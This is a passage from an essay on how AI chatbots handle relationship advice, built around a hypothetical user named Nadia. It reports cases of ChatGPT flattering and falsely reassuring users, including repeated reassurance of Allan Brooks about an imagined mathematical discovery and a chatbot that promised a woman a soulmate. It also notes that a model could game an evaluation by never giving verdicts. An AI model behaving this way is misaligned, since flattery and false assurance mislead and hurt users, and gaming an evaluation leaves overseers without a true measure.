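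OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully follow the Model Spec, as Newsroom America notes. The internal document that The New York Times reported on in November 2026 gives more detail about relationships. Faisal describes how OpenAI's model behaviour team reviewed ChatGPT's relationship advice and warned that it could escalate users' emotions, start analysing before it had enough context, and sound certain about things nobody can know, such as whether a man will love the user again. *Près de 15% des conversations avec ChatGPT portent sur des conseils* (Guyot, 2026) reports that both OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledge that overly categorical advice can inflame tensions.

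OpenAI told the Times that it is working with mental health experts to evaluate how new versions of ChatGPT respond to difficult relationship questions, but gave no completion date. Anthropic had trained Claude on invented relationship conversations earlier in the year. OpenAI's evaluation will change nothing unless the company acts on the results. If the evaluation only penalizes definite answers, a model could score well by never telling anyone that they had been wronged. It should include some quarrels in which the evidence supports a verdict, and others told twice, once from each side.

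### Is this paternalistic?

Nadia is an adult who asked a direct question, and she might resent being asked how she feels and whether she is ready for the answer. This objection would be good if the assistant were withholding a well-supported view for her own good. In the passage Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI warns against a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants, "substituting its own judgment, risking paternalism or worse".

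But with only her story, the assistant withholds judgment because it doesn't know enough about Owen, and it should be just as cautious about him if Nadia were calm. It can also tell her how little it knows. If she insists on a guess, it could share its full estimate without presenting it as a finding by saying, "From your account alone, it's only slightly more likely than not that he's mostly to blame. I wouldn't act on that."

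Asking permission every time could become patronizing. When Nadia begins with "Skip the sympathy, was he wrong?", she has already given permission, and the assistant should go straight to the loan. The safety question is mildly paternalistic because she didn't ask for it, but it takes only a few seconds to answer, and she is free to ignore the advice that follows. Once she has said clearly that she isn't afraid, the assistant should stop asking unless something she says later suggests otherwise.

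### Does a change of stance feel like betrayal?

Someone who has just poured out her troubles may feel tricked when the listener begins to criticize her. People can feel betrayed by a chatbot too. OPB's *ChatGPT promised to help her find her soulmate. Then it betrayed her* (2026) describes a woman named Small. When what the chatbot had promised her didn't arrive for the second time, it wrote that perhaps it was "just the voice that betrayed you". She was hurt and angry, and reread their conversations to work out what had happened.

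Small's experience was much stranger than a quarrel over savings, but it suggests that false assurances can hurt more than honest doubt. Allan Brooks's case suggests the same. Fortune (2026) reports that he spent more than 300 hours over three weeks talking to ChatGPT about what he believed was a revolutionary mathematical discovery. He repeatedly asked it for a reality check, and it kept reassuring him. Nadia's "Am I overreacting?" is also a request for a reality check. An assistant that answers only with comfort may seem loyal that evening, but she will have more reason to feel betrayed if she later learns it had doubts.

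The assistant can make a change of stance less jarring by never promising to be on her side. Early on, it can say, "I'm happy to just listen. If you want my opinion later, I'll give it honestly." She may still be hurt when it raises the messages, particularly if she has been crying, so it can let her choose when to discuss them. It doesn't need to take back its earlier sympathy, because finding out about the loan that way was a shock whether or not she should have looked.
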